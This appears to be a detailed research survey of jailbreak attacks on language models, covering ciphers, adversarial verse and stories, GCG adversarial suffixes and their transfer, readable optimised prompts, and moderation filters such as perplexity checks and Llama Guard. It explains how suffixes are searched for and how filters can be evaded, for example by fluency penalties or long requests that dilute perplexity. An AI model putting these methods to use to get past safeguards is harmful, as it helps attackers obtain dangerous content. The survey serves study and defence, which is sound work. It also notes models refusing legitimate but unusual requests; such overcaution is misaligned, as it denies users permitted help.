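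In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 was not capable enough to use some ciphers. They checked 50 answers for each cipher to see whether the answers were natural and relevant. GPT-3.5 never produced such an answer in Morse code or in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 did so 86% of the time in Morse code and 94% of the time in the Caesar cipher.

With the ASCII cipher, 48% of GPT-3.5's answers were usable, compared with all of GPT-4's. On requests about crime, 37.2% of GPT-3.5's answers and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. If all the unsafe answers were usable, about 78% of GPT-3.5's usable answers were unsafe, a higher share than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have given fewer unsafe answers because it handled the cipher badly, not because it was safer.

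The translation study contains a similar case. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 28.9% of requests in Hmong, a lower rate than in Zulu. This is weak evidence that it was safer in Hmong, because it refused just 4.6% of the requests and gave unclear answers to the other 66.5%. If GPT-4 had known Hmong better, the attack could have succeeded more often.

Hong and colleagues found signs of the same effect in newer models. Attacks that transform the prompt suppressed harmful answers on 24.1% of requests to the small open models, compared with 4.7% for the hosted models. Part of this gap arises because the open models gave harmful answers to more of the plain requests. Of the plain requests that each group answered harmfully, the transformations suppressed about 67% of the harmful answers from the open models and 46% from the hosted ones. For CodeChameleon alone, the shares were about 59% and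 16%, which fits the idea that the hosted models were much better at following the code.

Ministral 8B's figure fell from 55.2% when it was asked plainly to 24.8% under attack. This drop is harder to interpret because the lower figure averages all 16 black-box attacks, including some in ordinary English. Individual answers show more clearly what went wrong. Ministral produced a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked plainly, but returned nothing when the same request was hidden in a Python exercise. Another small model, Qwen3 8B, decoded a word from ASCII art but did not then do the harmful task.

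Failed decoding can't explain all of the suppression. Persuasive prompts in plain English had a 27.8% suppression rate on the open models, higher than most of the disguises. An assistant model wrote those prompts and may have softened the requests, or the added argument may have made the open models more likely to refuse. Phi-4 complied with the plain version of a drug-related request but explicitly refused the version that used ASCII art. A high suppression rate is therefore only indirect evidence that a model failed to decode the message.

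Most fixed disguises succeeded on almost none of the requests to GPT-5.2, so it seems to lie above the window for them. It had also refused every plain request, which left no compliance for the disguises to reduce, so the figures don't show directly whether it decoded the messages. It could probably follow the coding tasks, though, since the older GPT-4.1 followed them easily.

Claude Sonnet 4 appears to be above the window for most disguises but well inside it for CodeChameleon. Shida and colleagues describe safety training as prone to overfitting, meaning that the model learns the patterns in its training data too closely. This could explain why a model resists many disguises and still fails on one. The window may need to be defined separately for each pairing of model and disguise.

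More capable models are not automatically better at refusing disguised requests. Yuan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that more powerful models were less safe when they communicated in cipher, which fits Wei and colleagues' warning about scale. Developers seem to have since extended safety training to more kinds of text, and fixed disguises almost never worked on the two Claude models Franco tested in 2026. But ciphers still appeared in most of the expert attacks collected in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

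### Harmful requests in verse

Verse is harder to classify because it needs no key or decoding. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that asked for help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, or AI systems escaping human control. Each poem set a short scene and ended with an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers, with no follow-up. The average success rate was 62%.

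The researchers do not report how often the models answered prose versions of the same 20 requests. They call the poems their "top 20", which suggests they may have chosen the most effective ones from a larger set. The 62% is therefore evidence that some poems work well, but it does not measure how much the verse contributed.

In a larger experiment, Bisconti and colleagues compared harmful prompts in prose with the same prompts in verse. They had DeepSeek-R1, an open model, rewrite 1,200 prompts from the MLCommons benchmark as poems. They gave it five of the handwritten poems as examples of style and told it to keep the original request without making it more harmful. Across all the models, the success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. It rose by between 25 and 45 percentage points in each of the 12 categories of harm, so the effect does not depend on one topic.

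The table gives the results for nine of the models, in per cent.

| Model | 1,200 prompts in prose | The same prompts in verse | 20 handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8 | 76.7 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.9 | 55.4 | 90 |
| Grok 4 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 35 |
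| GPT-5 nano | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 10 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 | 62 |

"Universal" in the paper's title is too strong, because verse barely changed the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5 nano and slightly lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5. The success rate in verse also varied widely by provider, averaging 72.0% on DeepSeek's models, 8.7% on OpenAI's and 5.2% on Anthropic's. Prose rates were below 10% for all three providers, so how often a model refused plain requests was a poor guide to how it would handle verse.

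Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The judges counted an answer as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no instructions, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they note that language models used as judges tend to label too many answers harmful. The same judges scored the prose and the verse, so the increase from prose to verse is more reliable than either rate alone.

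The researchers also argue that smaller models were safer, perhaps because they could not work out the metaphors, which would put them below the capability window. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with attacks in verse succeeding 1.5% of the time against the nano version, 3.7% against mini and 6.1% against the full model. But the rates for Google's three models were all between 64.8% and 66.7%, and Qwen3 32B was more vulnerable than the larger Qwen3 Max. Another explanation from Bisconti and colleagues is that small models refuse by default when an input is strange or ambiguous.

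### Does a change of style count as obfuscation?

Verse counts as obfuscation if the term means changing the form of a request while keeping its meaning recoverable. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applies the explanation given for other disguises to verse, arguing that safeguards fail to recognise harmful intent in styles far from instructional prose. But a rhyming request for malware is still obviously a request for malware, while a Morse message is unreadable to anyone who doesn't know the code. If rhyme alone made a model comply, the model would have failed to apply its training to a request whose meaning was plain.

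Besides rhyme and metre, the poems used metaphors and imagery, and replacing a dangerous object with a harmless image is much like using a code word. They also set the request in a small story, as role-play attacks do. Testing a poem that names the dangerous object and a prose request that keeps the metaphor would help to separate these effects. Bisconti and colleagues ran neither test and acknowledge that they did not isolate which features of the poems weakened refusals.

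For now, verse is best classed as obfuscation when its imagery hides what the user wants, and as a "stylistic attack" when the meaning remains obvious. A prompt can also set the style of the answer. Wei and colleagues describe asking a model to avoid long words, which makes its usual professionally worded refusals less likely. This method belongs under competing objectives because it doesn't hide the request.

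In a follow-up study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) mixed style with other techniques even more. They placed harmful material inside 40 short cyberpunk stories and asked each model to analyse the story using categories that the folklorist Vladimir Propp developed for folktales, such as the point at which the hero receives guidance. That part of the plot contained the harmful procedure, so a thorough analysis would spell it out. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average across 26 models, 25 of which had also been in the poetry study.

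OpenAI's models had been among the most resistant to the poems, but the stories succeeded against them 35% to 57% of the time. The researchers found no substantial effect of model size, unlike with the poems. The stories may require less interpretation, since the model has a clear task and the prompt already contains much of the relevant material.

That also makes the 71.3% figure hard to interpret. The attacker had already written part of the harmful procedure into the story, and the judges decided whether the answer was harmful, not how much the model had added. An answer that repeated the attacker's text could count as a success even if it gave the attacker little new help.

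Even the models that refused rarely pointed out the harmful material in the stories. Most declined in general terms or gave a minimal answer. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that these models were reacting cautiously to an unusual prompt without recognising the attack. If so, a model with a low attack success rate can seem to have passed the capability window when it has only learned to avoid strange requests. Such a model may also refuse a literature student's genuine request for the same kind of analysis.

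## Universal adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string added after a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged, whereas a poem or persona jailbreak rewrites it. A computer search builds the string token by token to make the model more likely to comply. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation. The attacker only needs a way to measure which of two strings comes closer to working, and doesn't need to understand why.

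*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that most later methods build on. Earlier automatic searches had mostly failed against safety-trained chat models, and jailbreaks took a lot of manual work.

### Aiming at the first words of the answer

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that raise the probability that the model's answer opens by agreeing and restating the request, with "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. As in prefix injection, a model that opens this way will probably go on to answer, because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. The probability of a particular harmful text would be a worse target, because most requests have many possible answers and a text written for one request doesn't help find a suffix that works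 on others.

The target restates the request because a suffix could make "Sure" more likely without producing an answer, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result from a GCG attack on two Qwen2.5 models, which complied but then wrote about Marvel characters or gave fitness tips. Their answers averaged 0.05 and 0.03 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

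Write x for the request with its suffix, and t₁, …, t_H for the tokens of the target opening. The search tries to minimise the loss:

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x)

A loss of 2.3 means the model has a 10% chance of producing the whole opening, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. The search can change only the suffix's tokens.

### A search guided by gradients

The suffixes were 20 tokens long. The Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes and about 640,000 ways to change a single token in any one of them. Running the model on all 640,000 changes at every step would take far too long.

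GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements for each position in the suffix. It treats the choice of token as if it could vary smoothly and calculates which replacements should reduce the loss most. These estimates are rough because swapping one token for another is a jump rather than a small change. GCG therefore runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, measures the actual loss of each candidate and starts the next step from the best one. Zou and colleagues scored 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, or about 256,000 for one suffix.

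The older AutoPrompt method works in nearly the same way as GCG but picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Both methods succeeded on 98% of unseen requests to Vicuna, a weakly protected open model. On Llama 2 7B, AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% and GCG on 84%, so considering every position at once seems to help most against a better-protected model.

The gradients may contribute less to GCG than its name suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to indirect prompt injection against agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. On one small model, replacing the gradient-based shortlist with random proposals gave a success rate of about 33%, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. The random version doesn't need gradients, but it still needs the model's output probabilities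 to compute each candidate's loss.

### One suffix for many requests

To find a suffix that works on more than one request, Zou and colleagues added up the losses. If s is the suffix, rⱼ is the j-th request and Lₘ is the loss on model m, the search minimises:

Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(rⱼ + s)

Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests and scaled the gradient from each so that no single request dominated the shortlist. The search started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far, which gave better results than starting with all 25. Adding losses across models is just as simple if the models divide text into the same tokens. They combined two sizes of Vicuna in some runs and added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model, in one run.

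A universal suffix can work on many requests to one model without working on any other model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls success across requests to the same model intra-model transfer, and success on other models inter-model transfer. Here, "universality" means success across requests, and "transfer" means success on a model that the search did not use.

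The evidence for universality is strong. On Llama 2 7B, one suffix built from 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes built for one request each succeeded on only 56% of those requests. Building the suffix from 25 requests may have kept the search from settling on a string that suited one request's wording but didn't reliably produce a full answer.

Even a suffix built for one request often works on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 such suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

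A longer search doesn't necessarily produce a more universal suffix. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes whose loss was still high when the search ended worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, and the most universal of all, at 93.1%, was one of these. The paper suggests that further searching fits a suffix too closely to its original request. A ten-step search, which takes seconds, produced a suffix that worked on 30% of other requests to Mistral 7B. The suffix may not have caused all of these successes, since a related model, Ministral 8B, often answers harmful requests without any attack.

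### The 2023 results on commercial models

Zou and colleagues then tested their suffixes with 388 new requests on models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the success rates in per cent. They used Vicuna and Guanaco to search for the single suffix. The last column counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, one of which was made by joining the other three.

| Model | Plain request | Request to begin with "Sure, here's" | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
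|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

These results drew wide attention because the attacker needed no access to the commercial models beyond sending a message. Asking openly for an agreeable start did little, so the suffixes were clearly doing something more. But the best-known figures come from the last column, which gives the attacker four tries. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to produce a harmful answer to each prompt. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%.)

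The joined suffix by itself raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long string and asked what the user meant. When the attack failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request, and nearly all of the reworded requests then succeeded.

### GCG on later models

Luo and Han included transferred GCG suffixes in their 2026 comparison. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved with the suffixes, next to the rates for plain requests with five tries. Judging from the figures, the GCG attacks probably had three tries per goal.

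| Model | Plain request, any of five tries | GCG, average try | GCG, any try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 97.0 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 23.7 | 42 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 26.7 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 98.3 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 12.7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 1.3 | 2 |

GCG still worked almost every time on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It succeeded slightly more often than plain requests on GPT-4o and slightly less often on Claude Sonnet 4. Not all attacks in the same group followed this pattern. One that Luo and Han list as "Adaptive" achieved 44% of goals on Claude Sonnet 4 with repeated tries, but only 9% on GPT-4o.

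Hofer and colleagues also found that GCG transferred poorly to newer models. They took injections that had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them on seven other models. The success rate stayed below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, injections built for many tasks reached 7.7%. They did much better within the Qwen family, with 36.0% on Qwen3 32B, compared with 47.5% on Qwen3 4B. An injection counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which is harder to achieve than getting a model to write a harmful paragraph, so these rates may understate how well a jailbreak suffix would transfer.

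GCG can also do badly when the attacker has the weights. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the five small open models answered an average of 8.2% of requests under GCG, compared with 36.0% of the same requests when asked plainly. GCG induced harmful answers to 3.8% of requests and suppressed them on 31.7%. The logged average was 16.4 queries per request, so the search may have been much shorter than the original paper's.

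### Why studies disagree about transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes transferred unusually easily to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. A suffix that exploits a behavior Vicuna learned from those answers may also work on GPT-3.5. Hofer and colleagues' results within the Qwen family fit this explanation.

Adversarial suffixes don't always transfer, even between models in the same family. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran GCG on the same combinations of models as Zou and colleagues and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. Some transferred to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, but on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, they worked no better on average than plain requests. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction.

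The resistant models had all learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, as described in the first section, while Vicuna and similar models had learned mainly by imitating examples. Meade and colleagues found the models trained by imitation far easier to attack, even when they seemed just as safe on plain requests. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes built for that model raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

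That is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B, but the two studies measured success differently. Meade and colleagues judged the answers with a filter model, Llama Guard, whereas they say the earlier study matched phrases. They also used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original ones mentioned bombs. Phrase matching may have inflated the earlier rate, and a suffix can look more universal if many of the requests are nearly the same. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier study, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

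Results also depend on chance, because the search samples its candidates at random. When Meade and colleagues built three suffixes for the two Llama 2 models together, two of them produced no harmful answers. A study that reports its best suffix can therefore reach a very different conclusion from one that averages several runs. Results also depend on when the search stops. Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of a search, then declined as the suffix became fitted to the source models.

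Later tests on closed models are also hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues showed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and the companies may have trained their models or adjusted their filters to stop these suffixes. If a suffix no longer works, testers cannot easily tell whether the company blocked these suffixes specifically or improved its defenses in general.

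Some variants still transfer well. *SlotGCG* (2026) lets the search place tokens at different positions in the prompt instead of only at the end. Using Vicuna 7B and 50 requests, it produced a universal attack that matched or outperformed the original suffixes on the 388 requests from the 2023 study. The researchers chose their target models to match that study's evaluation, so the result is better evidence of an improved search than of how well newer models resist attack.

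Ball and colleagues looked for features that predict when transfer will succeed. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models. Within each model, many suffixes worked for some requests, while almost none worked for others. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama, so the transfer rate between two models depends on which one the suffixes came from.

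Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. The refusal direction, which separates a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, was a better predictor. A request was easier to jailbreak if its activations were less aligned with that direction, and a suffix worked on more requests if it pushed the activations further the opposite way. Ball and colleagues measure this push as a·v − a′·v, where a is the activation for the plain request, a′ is the activation with the suffix, and v is the refusal direction. Movement in other directions mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model.

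### How suffixes dominate the last tokens before the answer

A meaningless string can push a model away from refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced this effect to a few tokens that the user doesn't write. The software adds them after the user's message to mark where the answer begins. These tokens are the same for every request, but their representations inside the model vary with the rest of the prompt, because a mechanism called attention builds each token's representation partly from those of earlier tokens.

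In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to these last tokens. Almost all of the attacks then failed, while blocking attention from the suffix to other tokens made them fail only occasionally. The block might have worked by preventing the agreeable opening, so they repeated the test with the opening already written for the model. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening it was optimized to produce.

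An experiment in the opposite direction used 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the last tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made the model give a harmful answer in most cases, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues break the attention output into one vector per earlier token. If yᵢ is the contribution of token i to the last token before the answer, and y is the sum of all these contributions, the dominance of the suffix is:

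D = (Σ yᵢ over the suffix) · y / ‖y‖²

The scores of all tokens add up to 1, so D is roughly the suffix's share of the information arriving at that point. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other suffixes compared, including a handwritten jailbreak and ordinary instructions about style. The contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

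Suffixes with greater dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between dominance in one of Gemma's later layers and universality was 0.55. This correlation is moderate, but the most universal suffixes all had very high dominance. The relation also held among attempts that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack. When the researchers rewarded dominance during the search, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

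Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defence on the same finding. They took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the last tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The table shows the effect on 1,500 GCG prompts, in per cent.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 |

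With the defence, attack success fell by more than half on every model, and scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points. But the suffixes were made before the defence existed. An attacker who knew about it could search for suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker links. The defence also requires control over the model's internal computations, so a company that reaches a model through someone else's interface could not use it. The experiments covered only three small models, and the main analysis covered only one.

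### Readable optimised prompts

A perplexity filter can flag a string of random-looking tokens because such text is improbable, so researchers had a reason to look for optimised prompts that read like ordinary language. Some GCG suffixes already contain traces of meaning. Zou and colleagues found a fragment that resembled an instruction to restate the first sentence and begin with "Sure", although the search had started from an arbitrary string and did not favour readable text.

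AutoDAN, published later in 2023, starts from handwritten DAN-style role-play prompts. A genetic algorithm swaps words and sentences between versions and keeps those most likely to make the target model begin its reply by agreeing. AdvPrompter, from 2024, trains a second language model to write a readable suffix for each new request. Training takes time, but the model can then produce a suffix in seconds without a new search. The attacker can reuse this model on different requests, so no single suffix has to work on all of them.

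These methods have to satisfy two aims at once. AdvPrompter's objective shows the conflict in a simple form:

minimise L_attack(s) + λ · L_fluency(s)

L_attack is the loss on the agreeable opening, as in GCG. L_fluency is high when the suffix s is unlikely as ordinary text after the request, and λ sets the weight of this term. When λ is zero, the search can use any string. As λ rises, it has to reject strings that work well but read badly. Adding the fluency term therefore cannot lower the attack loss that a perfect search would reach.

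Real searches are far from perfect, though, and readable prompts often do better in practice. AutoDAN averaged 60.9% on the five open models in Hong and colleagues' tests, while GCG averaged 8.2%. AutoDAN induced harmful answers to 33.7% of requests and suppressed them on only 8.9%. It probably gains from starting with prompts that people had already found to work, and it logged about ten times as many queries as GCG. COLD-Attack, which also limits how conspicuous its text may be, averaged 27.8%, so readability alone doesn't explain AutoDAN's result.

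*GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) compares the two kinds of suffix more directly. Its genetic algorithm, which needs no access to the model's weights, achieved success rates on a small Llama model of 19.6% with meaningful suffixes and 12.0% with meaningless ones, compared with 6.0% for plain requests. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model to guide the search towards coherent text. It reports success rates of 88% on Llama 3 8B, 94% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% on Mistral 7B. A search can now find fluent suffixes that succeed most of the time against small open models.

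### Computing cost and access to weights

Hofer and colleagues measured how long the search takes on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. GCG took about 1.5 hours to build an injection for one task and 21.9 hours to build one for 18 tasks together. TAP, which searches for readable prompts, took about 0.6 and 2.4 hours. It also had a higher success rate on Qwen3 4B, about 45% compared with 24% for GCG. An attacker can reuse a universal string without searching again, which may justify a long search, but only if the string keeps working.

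Standard GCG also needs a model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model has to search on an open one and hope that the suffix transfers. Genetic algorithms avoid this by trying strings on the target itself, but sending thousands of trial prompts to a commercial service is slow and easy to notice. The genetic-algorithm suffixes in *GAS-Leak-LLM* also lost much of their effect on other models.

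A suffix is most useful against a public service that runs an open model, such as a company's chatbot built on Llama. The attacker can download the same weights, take as long as needed to find a suffix, and send only the finished message. The suffix doesn't need to transfer to a different model, although the service may have retrained the model or added a system prompt that the attacker can't see. Someone who runs an open model privately doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove the model's refusal direction or retrain it.

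## How content moderation screens prompts and answers

Xin and colleagues write a chatbot that has both an input filter and an output filter as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the user's message. The inner filter passes P on if it looks safe and otherwise returns nothing or a standard refusal. The outer filter treats the model's answer in the same way. A jailbreak of this system succeeds only if neither filter flags anything and the answer is still harmful and on target.

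### What each filter can read

An input filter checks the prompt as the attacker wrote it, including any persona, override command or strange suffix. It has to classify the prompt before anyone knows whether the model would comply. The simplest output filters check only the answer. They can let harmless refusals and confused replies through, and they can block a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent. But they may misjudge an answer that makes sense only alongside the question, such as a list of quantities and temperatures that doesn't name the product.

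*Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for a widely used moderation model, describes the trade-off between input and output filtering. Input filtering stops an unsafe request before the model processes it. Output filtering gives the model a chance to answer a risky question safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations than output filtering but also caused more refusals.

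### Detection, pass and false positive rates

Xin and colleagues measure filters with a detection rate for each stage and a pass rate for the whole system:

- Input detection rate: the share of attack prompts that the filter flags
- Output detection rate: the share of answers to those prompts that the filter flags
- Pass rate: the share of attack prompts flagged at neither stage

Suppose researchers send 100 attack prompts and run both filters on every one. The input filter flags 70 prompts and the output filter flags 40 answers, with 30 attacks flagged by both. At least one filter therefore flags 80 attacks (70 + 40 − 30), so the pass rate is 20%. Multiplying the two miss rates (30% × 60%) would give 18%, which is correct only if the filters make mistakes independently.

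A pass rate can overstate how many attacks worked, because it includes prompts that passed moderation but were then refused by the model. If 20 of 100 prompts passed and the model refused 15 of them, at most five attacks produced a harmful answer.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a filter flags. It matters because most users are not attackers. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags about 111 harmless messages for every attack it catches. Most filters give each message a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

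### Perplexity filters

In 2023, two teams tried to detect GCG suffixes by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. The result is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. Two invented texts of four tokens show the difference:

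| Text | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 4 |
| Random-looking string | 0.01, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.001 | 1,000 |

Real sentences often have a higher perplexity than the one in the table, especially short ones, which give the model little context. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small early model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Adding a second "d" to the last word raises it to 1,045.

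Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts they had made with GCG. All the prompts that no longer contained the search's starting string scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the examples scored above 1,000. A threshold of 1,000 would catch most of the suffixes, but also the misspelt film review. Program code, mathematics, text in other languages and very short messages can score just as high.

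GCG prompts are long, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. On the test set, it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

A long request can hide a suffix from a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt. If 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also tested a windowed filter, which scores the prompt in short stretches and flags it if any stretch exceeds the threshold. Both filters caught nearly all GCG prompts made for five open models. But the windowed filter also flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions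 and the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3%, which the team considered too many to block.

Jain and colleagues then added a penalty for high perplexity to the attacker's search. With a small penalty, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger penalty, the attack failed because the search could not find strings that were both fluent and effective. Newer methods such as AutoDAN often find such strings.

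In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) try to detect fluent suffixes by tracking how the model's uncertainty changes over the prompt. They measure the model's normal uncertainty on the fixed system prompt, then check whether uncertainty stays high as the model reads the user's message. A suffix should cause a lasting rise, unlike the brief spike caused by a single surprising word.

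Perplexity filters need little computation. They can run on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the check might add no computation, because a model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway. In Google's tests, the filter worked very well against an attack that produced gibberish but poorly against one that produced readable text.

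A perplexity filter should therefore catch optimised suffixes, unless the search has made them fluent. It should miss instruction overrides and role-play, which are ordinary prose. It may catch ciphers and other obfuscated instructions that look like random characters. Alon and Kamfonas suggest this but did not test it. A filter based on an English model may also flag a request translated into Zulu, but it would be just as likely to flag a harmless message in Zulu.

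### Classifiers trained on harmful content

Developers instead train most moderation models to detect harmful meaning, using examples of safe and unsafe text and usually starting from a general language model. Meta began one well-known line of these models with *Llama Guard* (2023). The current version, Llama Guard 4, came out in April 2025 and was still listed as the guard model on Meta's developer site in August 2026.

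Llama Guard 4 is a language model with 12 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics processor. The operator's software gives it the text to check and a list of forbidden categories. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The 14 categories include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, hate and self-harm. Operators can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their own rules, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. To get a score instead of a verdict, Meta's documentation for the previous version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, recommends using the probability that the first word of the output is "unsafe".

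In Meta's tests on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. These figures are averages over the categories, and they measure how well the model sorts ordinary safe and unsafe answers, not how well it detects jailbreaks. They suggest that an unsafe answer is more likely to get past the filter if it is in a language other than English, even one the filter supports.

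The filter requires an additional run of a fairly large model on each message, each answer or both. It outputs only a few words, so it uses less compute than a chat model of the same size writing a full reply.

An input classifier of this kind should do well when the harmful request is still readable. Most overrides and many role-play prompts state the request somewhere among their other instructions, and an optimised suffix comes after a plain request. A cipher or a split request can hide the harm from the classifier, and a persuasive message can make a harmful request look legitimate.

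An output classifier doesn't depend on the form of the attack, as long as the answer is in plain language. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) made suffixes with three methods, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 52% to 56% of the resulting answers for each method. But if the model answers in code, the output classifier has the same difficulty as the input classifier.

### Detectors trained on attack phrasing

Prompt Guard, also from Meta, screens prompts for attacks rather than harmful content. The second version labels a prompt malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is dangerous or the attempt is likely to work. It would flag a command to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem. An operator also needs a content classifier, because Prompt Guard would not flag a polite request for a bomb recipe.

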